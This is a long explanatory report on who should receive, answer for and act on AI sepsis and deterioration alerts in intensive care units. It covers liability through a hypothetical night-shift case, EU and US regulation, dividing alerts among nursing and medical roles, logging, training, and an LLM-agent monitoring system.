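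Years in medicine had a different effect from practice with the tool. Clinicians with more than ten years' experience trusted the AI about as much overall as the others did, but the gap between their trust ratings for right and wrong advice was 0.7 points larger. Choudhury and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and don't report whether the more experienced clinicians also rejected more of the wrong advice.

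## Who is responsible when an alert is ignored or wrongly followed?

Clinicians are accountable for how they respond to an alert, whether or not they trust it. Several people are usually involved in the response, and a court may hold someone liable other than the person who made the worst decision. The software records some of what each person did but very little about why, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

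### An alert at 3 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, a 64-year-old woman is in an American surgical ICU two days after a bowel operation. At 3:00 a.m. a sepsis alert appears in her chart. The bedside nurse opens it at 3:04, finds that the patient's hands are cool and her pulse is 112, selects "notified physician" and phones the intern at 3:10. The intern, who is admitting another patient, opens the woman's chart at 3:25, attributes the fast pulse to pain, and decides to wait for the 6:00 blood tests without examining her or calling the resident. The nurse sees the patient's blood pressure gradually fall but doesn't phone again. The attending first hears of the alert at 7:45 rounds, orders antibiotics and calls the surgeons, who find a leak in the bowel. The patient survives, but her kidneys fail.

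| | Professional duty | What the patient's lawyer might argue | What the software recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Check the patient, tell someone who can treat her, and go higher if nothing happens | The nurse should have called again, or called the resident, as her blood pressure fell | Alert opened at 3:04, "notified physician" selected |
| Intern | Assess the patient and know when to call a senior | A careful intern would have gone to the bedside or asked for help | Chart opened at 3:25, no order |
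| Attending | Supervise, and make clear when trainees must call | Nobody had told the intern to call about an alert | Nothing before 7:45 |
| Hospital | Provide enough staff, training and a working alert | One intern was covering too many patients | Every alert and every response in the unit |

The intern did worst by professional standards. Alerts in the invented unit are right one time in four, so the intern could reasonably doubt this one but should still have spent ten minutes examining the patient. The attending may share the fault. American programs have to tell trainees which events require a call to a senior, and if sepsis alerts weren't on the list, the intern had to guess whether to call at 3:25 in the morning.

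A patient who sues has to prove more than a lapse. In both the United States and Germany, the patient must show that the clinician owed them care, that the care fell below what the law expects, and that this failure caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The causal link can be the hardest part. Suppose 40% of patients like this one lose kidney function if treatment starts at eight, and 30% do if it starts at four. Among those treated late whose kidneys fail, the share who owe it to the delay is:

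(40 − 30) ÷ 40 = 25%

American civil courts generally ask whether the failure more likely than not caused the harm, and 25% falls well short of that. To meet that standard, the delay would have to more than double the risk. The claim could therefore fail even though the intern was careless, but some states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. A smaller lapse with a patient who needed urgent treatment could lead to much larger damages, so liability is a poor guide to who behaved worst.

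### What the record leaves out

The log in this case would contain the same "notified physician" entry if the nurse had selected it and then forgotten to phone. The intern's reason for waiting is recorded only if the intern wrote a note. Harrison and colleagues' study of unanswered icons at Mayo Clinic showed that a missing response is no easier to interpret.

Investigators also tend to start from patients who came to harm. If an intern waited on all 128 alerts in the invented unit, 96 of those decisions would turn out fine and nobody would review them. Investigators would review only some of the other 32, and in each case the records would include a correct warning that the intern appears to have ignored.

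Dismissing sepsis alerts can be routine. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician on a Boston hospital's general medical service said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Another clinician thought false positives were tolerable when the condition was serious. Both positions are reasonable, but the first clinician will have much more to explain if they dismiss an alert that turns out to be correct.

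### The same night with a false alert

Now suppose the bowel is intact and the woman's fast pulse comes from pain and a weak heart. The alert is false, but the intern believes it and orders antibiotics and two litres of fluid without leaving the workroom. An X-ray from the previous evening shows fluid in her lungs. The nurse starts the drip at 3:20, and by 5:00 she needs a ventilator.

The intern still had a duty to assess the patient first, and the X-ray makes this a plain case of automation bias. The nurse bears more responsibility this time, because nurses are supposed to question orders that look unsafe, and this nurse had been watching the woman breathe. The attending again knew nothing until morning.

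However, the record has improved and now shows an alert at 3:00 and treatment 20 minutes later. This would count as a success in a report on how promptly staff complete the sepsis bundle, like the one Duke sent its rapid response nurses.

The hospital's responsibility is also easier to see in this version. Someone chose a threshold at which three in four alerts are false. That choice was defensible because a stricter threshold would have missed more crises. But no one on the night shift made it, and patients like this one and whoever treats them bear the consequences.

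### How mock jurors judged physicians

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage physicians from following unusual AI advice, since courts tend to favor standard care. Tobia and colleagues tested this in an American experiment, which Tacconelli and colleagues repeated in 2023 and 2024 with members of the public in the United States and Germany and with German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

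Each participant read one version of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and her physician accepted or rejected the advice. She came to harm in every version, and participants had to assume that the physician's decision was the cause. They rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

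| Average rating | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public (1,202) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German public (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

All three groups judged a physician more reasonable for accepting the AI's standard advice than for rejecting it. For nonstandard advice, the researchers conclude that accepting and rejecting were equivalent. This is convincing for the American public, where the data allow a difference of at most about 0.4 points, but less so for the German physicians, whose ratings for accepting could be as much as 0.67 points higher. That is nearly as large as their 0.72-point gap for standard advice, so these physicians may favor colleagues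 who follow the AI whether or not its advice is standard.

Following a sepsis alert usually means giving standard care, which is to examine the patient, take cultures and treat early. The intern who waited therefore resembles the physician with the lowest ratings, and the intern who gave fluid for a false alert resembles one with high ratings, even though both patients came to harm. A resident guided by these ratings would treat on every alert, which in the invented unit would mean three unnecessary courses of treatment for every useful one.

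The comparison is limited because participants rated a physician who chose a chemotherapy dose alone. They did not rate anyone responding to a warning at night, such as a nurse who phoned once or an intern whose supervisor was asleep at home. Nothing suggests that the ratings would stay the same if an X-ray contradicted the advice. Every average in the table is also above the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards calling even the worst-rated physician reasonable.

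### What clinicians expect to answer for

Most ICU clinicians seem to accept responsibility for responding to alerts. *Facilitators and Barriers to Interacting With Clinical Decision Support in the ICU* (Wong, Berenbrok and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physicians and pharmacists in several countries. Of these, 75% said that responding to alerts was part of their job, though 56.5% reported alert fatigue. The survey covered all kinds of decision support and included no nurses, who in many hospitals receive the alert first. Only about 15% of those invited replied.

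ICU nurses in Istanbul expected to take the blame for following wrong advice from an AI. Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held seven online focus groups with 38 of them between April and June 2026 for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability*. The nurses discussed five imagined situations, including one in which an AI gave persuasive but misleading advice. If a nurse followed such advice without question and the patient was harmed, one said, "then the fault is ours. We cannot blame AI." The nurses would therefore check everything at the bedside, against both the monitor and the patient. Another nurse said that they question doctors' orders too, so they could hardly follow an AI's directly.

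By that standard, the nurse in the second version of the 3 a.m. case should have stopped the drip. But 35 of the 38 participants had rarely or never used AI for problems in the ICU, and only four had ten or more years' experience. They were describing what they would expect of themselves rather than what they do on a busy night after several alerts.

An ICU nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* was much less confident of being heard. The nurse said that "nurses carry risk but not authority" and saw no acceptable way to object if a doctor ordered something because of an AI and the nurse thought it was wrong.

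Perhaps each account is right about a different situation. A nurse can usually delay a treatment that looks dangerous, at least until someone explains it, but can't order an antibiotic that a doctor has decided to withhold. Nurses therefore have more power to stop a false alert from doing harm than to make anyone act on a true one. If a doctor ignores a true alert, a nurse can only call again or call someone more senior.

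Hierarchy may matter less when a tool helps with a decision that nurses can make themselves. *Barriers and facilitators for intensive care nurses in using clinical decision support* is a 2026 survey of ICU nurses about software that checks whether two drugs can run through the same IV line. The nurses reported no loss of autonomy, and most said their senior colleagues' opinions of the software were not relevant to them. A nurse who learns that two drugs are incompatible can use another line without first persuading a doctor.

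Hospitals also differ in whether they let nurses overrule an alert. Emergency nurses in San Diego could dismiss one by answering that they did not suspect an infection, a clinical judgment they may have to defend. Nurses in Brisbane had to call a doctor about a high score. A nurse who follows that rule has little to answer for, but doctors get more unnecessary calls.

Doctors in Jordan worried about disagreeing with the software. A senior cardiologist said that a doctor who overrules an AI that proves right will have to explain why, but a doctor who follows one that proves wrong is still the professional in charge. A psychiatrist said that, without any law on the question, each decision made with AI felt "like standing on sand." Several of the 22 interviewees wanted defined responsibilities for developers, hospitals and clinicians, and legal protection for clinicians who follow a validated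 tool in good faith. Many said they would stick to conventional practice until then, whatever the AI recommended.

Psychiatrists elsewhere gave similar answers in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One expected the doctor to be blamed even for a system's error, because "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it." Another wondered what would happen if a tool flagged a patient as a suicide risk and the psychiatrist, after talking to the patient, disagreed. An intern who examines a patient and decides that a sepsis alert is false is in much the same position, but has less standing to disagree.

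### Is it harder for a junior to say no?

A surgeon in the Jordanian study thought juniors might not feel able to question an AI's wrong answers, which it gives as confidently as its right ones. The most direct testimony from a junior comes from *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six American health systems worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children. They had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. Some cases came with AI recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong.

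Participants worried that ignoring a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. One surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in real life, assuming its developers had trained it to the best standard. Another thought ignoring it would be hard but possible, since physicians already overrule test results. In this study, therefore, only one person's account supports the idea that juniors find it harder to ignore a recommendation. In the Imperial simulation, juniors stopped unsafe advice nearly as often as seniors and asked for help far more.

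The participants' decisions suggest that wrong advice seldom misled them. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared before the participant had moved on, and 34 of these decisions ended in a wrong answer. But participants had already chosen 26 of those answers before they saw the recommendation, so it can have caused at most eight. Participants more often kept their own wrong answers despite correct advice. They kept 51 after a correct recommendation had appeared and corrected only 15.

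In a hospital, each of those 51 decisions could leave a record that a clinician was shown the right advice and didn't follow it. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that stored recommendations could become evidence in malpractice cases. They argue that if disagreeing with the software carries a legal risk, clinicians lose some of their authority but keep all of the responsibility. They want hospitals to write down who may overrule a recommendation and what protection that person has, with separate provisions for different members of the team.

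### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule about who should be in charge of an alert. As adopted in 2024, its Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that those people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override it.

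"Authority" may be the hardest of these requirements to meet in an ICU. Bedside nurses who were thoroughly trained in how an alert works, but had to pass on every alert whatever their own judgment, would hardly count as overseeing it. An intern who could dismiss an alert but had no training in it wouldn't qualify either.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment, the date is 2 December 2027. A predictive alert would probably fall under the 2028 date if it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

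Even after the deadline, an alert system that was already on the market can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The European Commission can also relax Articles 9 to 15 where medical device law already gives equal protection, which could weaken the design rules in Article 14. This power doesn't extend to Article 26, which applies to hospitals.

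In the meantime, hospitals have a weaker duty to their staff. The same regulation changed the AI literacy requirement, so employers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short online course might be enough to meet this duty, but it wouldn't tell an intern how often the unit's sepsis alert is wrong.

American rules concern the software more than the people using it. A 2016 statute exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets those conditions.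 It replaced a version from three weeks earlier.

An alert like the one at 3 a.m. does not qualify for the exemption. In a March 2026 presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the agency's Faruq and Deoras (2026) classed as a device, by way of example, any software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and sounds an alarm. Urgency is a large part of the reason. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from a few well-understood measurements, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

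Faruq and Deoras explain that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, because they lack time to consider other information. Regulating a predictive alert as a medical device puts obligations on the manufacturer, but whether the nurse, the intern or the attending was at fault remains a question for malpractice law and the hospital's own rules.

### Can staff answer for errors they cannot detect?

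Many clinicians would object that it seems unfair to blame people for responding wrongly to an alert if time pressure keeps them from properly weighing it against other evidence, and the FDA's reasoning supports that objection. When a score is built from forty measurements, an intern has no obvious place to look for the mistake.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their opinion of AI in general or how reliable they thought this one was. Scepticism about AI may therefore offer little protection against its errors, although judging a drug's effect in an experiment is quite different from examining a patient in an ICU.

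The usual reply is that clinicians are already responsible for how they use imperfect tests. Lactate can rise for reasons other than sepsis, and a physician who treats the number without looking at the patient can't blame the laboratory. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls the FDA's reasoning controversial on similar grounds, since physicians routinely make time-sensitive decisions.

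The reply seems right for the 3 a.m. case. The intern couldn't tell whether the model was working properly, but didn't need to. A few minutes would have been enough to notice the patient's cool hands and falling blood pressure in the first version, or to check the X-ray in the second. The same applies to a crisis that the model misses altogether, unless the patient looked well until collapsing, in which case nobody on the shift could fairly be blamed.

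The reply is much weaker when the fault lies in the model. Suppose the laboratory changes how it reports a result, and the share of alerts that are right falls from 25% to 15%. A bedside nurse in the 20-bed unit described earlier couldn't be expected to notice this 10-point drop, because an estimate based on a year's alerts has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. With lactate results, physicians learn over years how far to trust them, and laboratories check their machines against known samples.

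The hospital could detect a drop in the alerts' reliability by comparing them with what happened to the patients. The model sends about 154 alerts across the unit in a month of 60 shifts, which reduces the margin of error to about 7 points, so the hospital would have a good chance of spotting the drop within weeks. Clinicians can fairly be held responsible for not examining a patient, but the hospital should be held responsible when an alert becomes less reliable and nobody tells the staff.

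## How should an ICU divide alerts among its staff?

An ICU can prevent some failures like those on the 3 a.m. shift by deciding in advance who gets each alert, what information it includes and what happens if they don't respond. There is little evidence from ICUs, so most of these choices rest on results from other departments, on what staff say they want, or on reasoning about how a unit works.

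| Choice | A reasonable arrangement | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Bedside nurse first, with a copy to the charge nurse | Measured outcomes outside the ICU, which don't compare recipients; stated preferences |
| Content | What to check and whom to call for nurses; trends, cultures and past antibiotics for prescribers | Stated preferences |
| First hour after admission | No alerts to physicians | Measured alarm patterns, without patient outcomes |
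| Escalation | Automatic, if nobody has acted and the patient is getting worse | Reasoning only |
| Silencing | Each person silences only their own copy | Reasoning and stated preferences |
| Training | Different for each role | Stated preferences |
| Log | Who received, opened and answered each alert | Measured value for finding a model's faults, not yet for comparing roles |

### Who gets it first

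The strongest outcome data come from a trial that alerted nurses and physicians together. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes introducing a sepsis alert in 45 hospital wards, five at a time in random order, starting in 2019. The alert used a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. It went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. According to an NEJM summary, the wards were in Saudi Arabia and their staff had been trained to respond.

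Patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2025). They were more than twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours of an alert. But emergency resuscitation calls, new kidney replacement therapy and *C. difficile* infections, which often follow antibiotics, became more common. As with other sepsis alerts, the benefit could be smaller in an ICU. Because everyone received the alert, the trial can't show whether the benefit came from alerting nurses or physicians.

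Veeva's registry entry *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* describes a trial designed to separate the effects of alerting nurses and alerting prescribers. It lists 25,668 participants in four groups: one with no alert, one with an alert to the nurse, one with an alert to the prescriber, and one presumably with both. This comparison would be the most useful to an ICU, although the trial's alert also uses a fixed rule.

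Sending alerts to the bedside nurse first hasn't been tested in an ICU, so the case for it is mostly practical. The nurse is a few steps from the patient and would be interrupted far less often than a resident covering the whole unit. But a nurse who sees so few alerts can't learn how reliable they are. Copying the charge nurse on each alert would help, because the charge nurse would see alerts from the whole unit and could tell a colleague, for example, that a certain alert is usually wrong after surgery.

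In *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) showed ten ICU clinicians in Florida a prototype that uses patient records, cameras and wearable sensors to predict delirium and deterioration. The group agreed that bedside nurses should get alerts they can act on, such as one about noise at night, and that attendings should hear only about significant changes. One attending said of the noise and light data, "I don't want to be alerted," and thought it should go to the nurse.

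However, only one of the ten participants was a nurse and four were attendings, so the preference for sending more alerts to nurses came almost entirely from people who wouldn't receive them. Several participants were also already interested or involved in AI research.

A staff member dedicated to alerts can also follow only a limited number of patients. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a plan in which one physician assistant handles sepsis alerts for about 200 patients. On a typical shift, 10% of them (20 patients) need a check for missing treatment even without an alert. If the assistant could follow 30 patients, there would be room for only ten more flagged by alerts, and any others would have to wait, however good the predictions were. A dedicated role therefore makes more sense for one ICU than for a whole hospital.

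### What it should tell each role

Silvestri and colleagues interviewed clinicians at Penn, who wanted different information depending on their job. Physicians and advanced practice providers asked for the patient's past antibiotics, earlier culture results, and conditions such as cancer or a weakened immune system, all of which affect the choice of drug. Nurses didn't mention these and instead wanted help with the patient's immediate care and with explaining the risk to whoever writes the orders. Both groups wanted to see trends, and one nurse complained of alerts set off by a patient's first walk in two weeks.

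Many also liked a plainly stated risk, such as an 80% chance of septic shock within 24 hours. That may suit prescribers better than nurses, since the Brisbane nurses cared more about being told how to respond. These are stated preferences, and all the Penn clinicians had less than ten years of hospital experience. In Florida, the more experienced clinicians preferred to see the main risk factors and decide for themselves, while others wanted recommendations.

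One prediction could produce separate messages for the nurse and the resident. The nurse's message might show that the risk of circulatory failure has doubled since midnight and that blood pressure and urine output are falling, with an instruction to call the resident if the patient's hands are cool. The resident's message could add the last cultures, the current antibiotics and the lactate results with their times.

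The times of laboratory results matter because old results can make a risk score falsely low, as Noori and colleagues found with BEACON, the model in the Bern ICU. Among patients who developed circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that physicians order tests when they are worried, so it predicted a lower risk when there was no recent test.

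A nurse who knew that a low score was based on yesterday's lactate could ask for a new sample, or take one if the unit allows it. *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* describes a hospital where nurses draw lactate and blood cultures themselves after a positive screen, though antibiotics still need a physician's order. The tests are therefore already under way when the nurse calls the physician.

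Noori and colleagues also describe a small pilot in an ICU in Ho Chi Minh City, where a model monitors tetanus patients using data from a finger sensor. The designers intended to send warnings about a slipped sensor to nurses and warnings about worsening disease to doctors. During the pilot, the disease warnings went to a study clinician who wasn't treating the patients, so this division of alerts remains a design idea.

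### When to say nothing

The best-documented decision about withholding alerts comes from Bern. BEACON recalculates its scores every five minutes. Noori and colleagues logged its predictions for 212 emergency admissions over 114 days, producing 223,840 records. Staff had complained about alarms that went off just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all alarms in the log came in the first hour. The records cover an average of about 88 hours per admission, so alarms were roughly 17 times as frequent in that hour as in the rest of the stay.

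Some of this difference comes from the alarm rules. BEACON sends no alarms for a set period after each alarm, and this period keeps getting longer if the patient remains at high risk. So a patient who arrives in shock sets off an alarm immediately but relatively few later.

The early alarms weren't much use, because they were about as frequent in patients who later developed organ failure as in those who stayed stable, and physicians are usually at the bedside during admission anyway. The team therefore stopped notifying physicians of alarms in the first hour. The alarm pattern supports that decision, but the researchers don't report whether patients did better or worse afterwards.

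The log is part of a randomized trial in which two sections of the Bern ICU have periods with and without BEACON's alerts. The trial will compare deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure. Those results should show whether the alerts help, but not who should receive them.

Staff also want to be able to silence alerts themselves. The Penn clinicians preferred messages that let them keep working without responding first, much as most of the Emory interviewees preferred to be asked before a treatment changed. But one person's answer can stop everyone else from getting alerts about a patient, as San Diego's eight-hour block could. It would be safer if a nurse's answer silenced only the nurse's copy, and if the alert returned for everyone when the patient clearly got worse.

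Another sensible rule in the emergency department trial lets each person's reminder stop when their own part of the work is done. The prescriber gets no alert once someone has ordered sepsis treatment, but the nurse's alert depends on whether staff have completed the treatment or collected the samples.

Participants in Davidson and colleagues' study worried about who would be liable if someone muted an alert and the patient came to harm. A hospital should settle this question before it adds a mute button.

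### When nobody answers

Automatic escalation has the least evidence behind it. Some of the Florida clinicians suggested requiring nurses to notify a physician when a patient's score exceeds a set level, as in Brisbane. A physician assistant said that chart alerts are easy to forget among so many numbers, but hearing from a worried nurse "triggers something in my brain." However, participants also feared that compulsory responses would lead to unnecessary tests and treatment.

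A compromise is to escalate an alert only when the first person hasn't answered it. If bedside nurses in the 20-bed unit described earlier left one alert in five unanswered for 15 minutes, the resident would get an extra page about every other shift, which seems bearable.

This rule wouldn't have helped the woman with the bowel leak, because her nurse did answer. The software also needs to check whether anyone acted on the alert. It could page the resident when a patient's score has risen and 30 minutes have passed without an order or a note. The resident might then have heard about this woman at around 3:35, four hours before the attending did. The page should go to someone senior enough to change the plan, which fits Festor and colleagues' proposal that juniors use some tools only when a senior is available.

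*From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions* (2026), a set of expert recommendations on infections in critical care, recommends interrupting the bedside team only for high-risk findings that the software rates as high-confidence. Specialists would first review the doubtful ones. It also recommends that each ICU name an owner and a backup for the system, and write down who may override a result and how staff record disagreements. The document doesn't test these proposals.

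### What a log by role would show

Suppose the 20-bed unit sends each of its 154 alerts in a month to the bedside nurse, the resident and the attending at the same time, and logs who opens and who answers each one.

| | Sent | Opened | Answered | Answered, of those opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurses | 154 | 150 | 146 | 97% |
| Residents | 154 | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Attendings | 154 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
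| Total | 462 | 320 | 229 | 72% |

The residents answer almost every alert they see but miss more than half of the messages, so they need a different way of receiving them. Training them to take alerts more seriously would be a waste of time. The attendings see most of their alerts and leave them to others, so the hospital could probably stop sending alerts to attendings. Staff as a whole answered half of the messages, though a count by patient might show that somebody answered nearly every alert. Neither figure is much help in dividing alerts, because neither separates residents from attendings.

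The log could also record each person's grade, time in the unit and number of previous alerts. Reviewers could then look at interns separately instead of averaging them with other trainees. The log should also keep the score and the age of the data behind it, so that a reviewer can see what information the person had.

MedLog, the logging standard that Noori and colleagues used in Bern, has fields for users, outcomes and feedback. But the "user" can be a scheduled computer job, and the researchers note that crediting an individual is harder in a hospital team than in an outpatient clinic. For example, lactate testing rose from 60% in comparison periods to 74% in the four hours after a circulatory alarm, but the analysis doesn't show whether a nurse asked for the test, an intern ordered it, or an attending had seen the patient getting worse without noticing the alarm.

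Even an accurate record of who responded to alerts can be misread or misused. In the Vietnamese pilot, clinicians ignored alerts more often for patients with the most severe tetanus, perhaps because the danger was already obvious. If managers use the record to rank people, staff will soon learn to click on every alert.

A hospital can start logging before anyone receives an alert. The Bern team first ran BEACON silently for a short period. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) proposes a silent run for a kidney model, then a small pilot with named alert recipients and stopping rules.

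### Training and the nurse's job

*Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems*, a systematic review, found only nine studies that described how users were trained. The training ranged from a 45-minute session to two days followed by weekly supervision, so hospitals can learn little from the review about how much training is enough. Clinicians in Florida suggested workshops, online modules and pilot schemes. At Penn, an advanced practice provider wanted lectures on the evidence behind an alert, and a nurse recommended short meetings on the unit.

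Training should probably differ between roles more in content than in format. Nurses need to know which signs the model can't detect, and that they may call about a worrying patient whatever the score. Interns need to know how often the alert is wrong and exactly when to call a senior, and they need to know this on their first day because they may leave after a month. Attendings should practise asking a junior how the patient looks before asking for the score. No outcome data support these recommendations yet.

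How much responsibility nurses should take on is a larger question. In *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote studied it by analysing current ICU jobs and predicting how AI would change them. Bienefeld observed 30 morning shifts in six ICUs and interviewed 12 heads of units and of nursing. The paper counts about 559 nurses and physicians, or about 19 per shift, so it probably counts some people more than once.

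Nurses in these units depended on physicians for many decisions. The head of nurse education described nurses who clearly see that a patient needs a drug but have to wait for someone to authorise it, and suggested that these nurses might check with an AI and then act. The researchers also thought an experienced nurse who felt uneasy about a patient could check that feeling against an AI analysis before raising it with a physician. Both ideas would let nurses do more than pass on messages, but the first would also require changes to nurses' education and legal responsibilities.

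The same study predicts that if AI takes over monitoring, nurses will lose some of the problem-solving in their present work, and newer staff may never learn to notice when the system is wrong. The researchers did not measure these effects. They also grouped residents with attendings, left out nurses in training and observed no night shifts, so they can't say how the changes would differ by experience.

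A companion study, *Human-AI Teaming in the ICU* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2023), surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses about which tasks to automate. Both the data scientists and the clinicians accepted fully automated monitoring if it was reliable enough. One nurse said that with today's systems staff still have to watch the patient, "so it is more like a double effort." After three rounds of questions, 72.7% of the data scientists chose full automation. That is probably eight people, because the percentages for this part of the survey fit 11 respondents rather than 19.

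Ten of the 19 data scientists thought AI should help with diagnosis and nine did not, partly because some feared it would undermine what it means to be a doctor. All the clinicians wanted this help, as long as they kept the final decision. The researchers argue that if clinicians can't understand or control what the system does, responsibility should move to someone else, such as the manufacturer. By that standard, an ICU shouldn't hold a nurse responsible for an alert the nurse can't question or override.

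### When an AI agent raises the alert

Newer systems may automate some of these choices. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICUGuardian, a group of language-model agents that reviews a patient's record every hour and keeps notes on what has happened. It warns when the patient may soon need a treatment such as a ventilator. Staff can tell it in ordinary language what to watch for, and ask why it raised an alert.

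The study replayed 100 past ICU stays. ICUGuardian anticipated 48 of 61 new treatments with 271 alerts, while a single agent using the same language model anticipated 25 with 876 alerts. ICUGuardian sent fewer alerts partly because it held back repeats unless the patient had worsened. That rule caused only one of its 13 misses, which is some evidence for silencing repeats, though only from past records.

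Three ICU physicians, with nine, seven and four years' experience, then judged the timing of 46 alerts. They saw the patient's record only up to a given moment and didn't know whether that was the time of the alert or of the actual treatment. They found the alert's timing acceptable in 114 of 138 ratings (82.6%). The alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment, and ratings fell below the acceptable level when an alert came more than 12 hours before.

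The 82.6% covers only the 46 alerts that the researchers matched to a treatment the patient received. It leaves out the plainest false alarms, so it isn't the share of all ICUGuardian's alerts that were right. Of all 271 treatment alerts, 128 concerned a treatment that the patient never received during the stay. Most of those 128 coincided with a relevant abnormal measurement, so a visit to the bedside might still have been worthwhile.

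A 20-bed unit with patients like those in the study would get about 17 treatment alerts a day. An ordinary unit would get fewer, because the researchers favored stays in which such treatments happened, but someone would still have to decide who should get each alert. ICUGuardian sends the alerts to "the user" and doesn't distinguish between a nurse who could check a falling blood pressure and an attending who would decide on dialysis.

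Because it can answer questions, it could help nurses justify an alert on the phone, which Duke's nurses couldn't do. But an automated check found serious faults in 7.4% of its answers, and Yang and colleagues didn't ask nurses or interns to rate anything. The three physicians rated the answers to their own questions very differently. One considered 19% ready to use unchanged, and another 79%.
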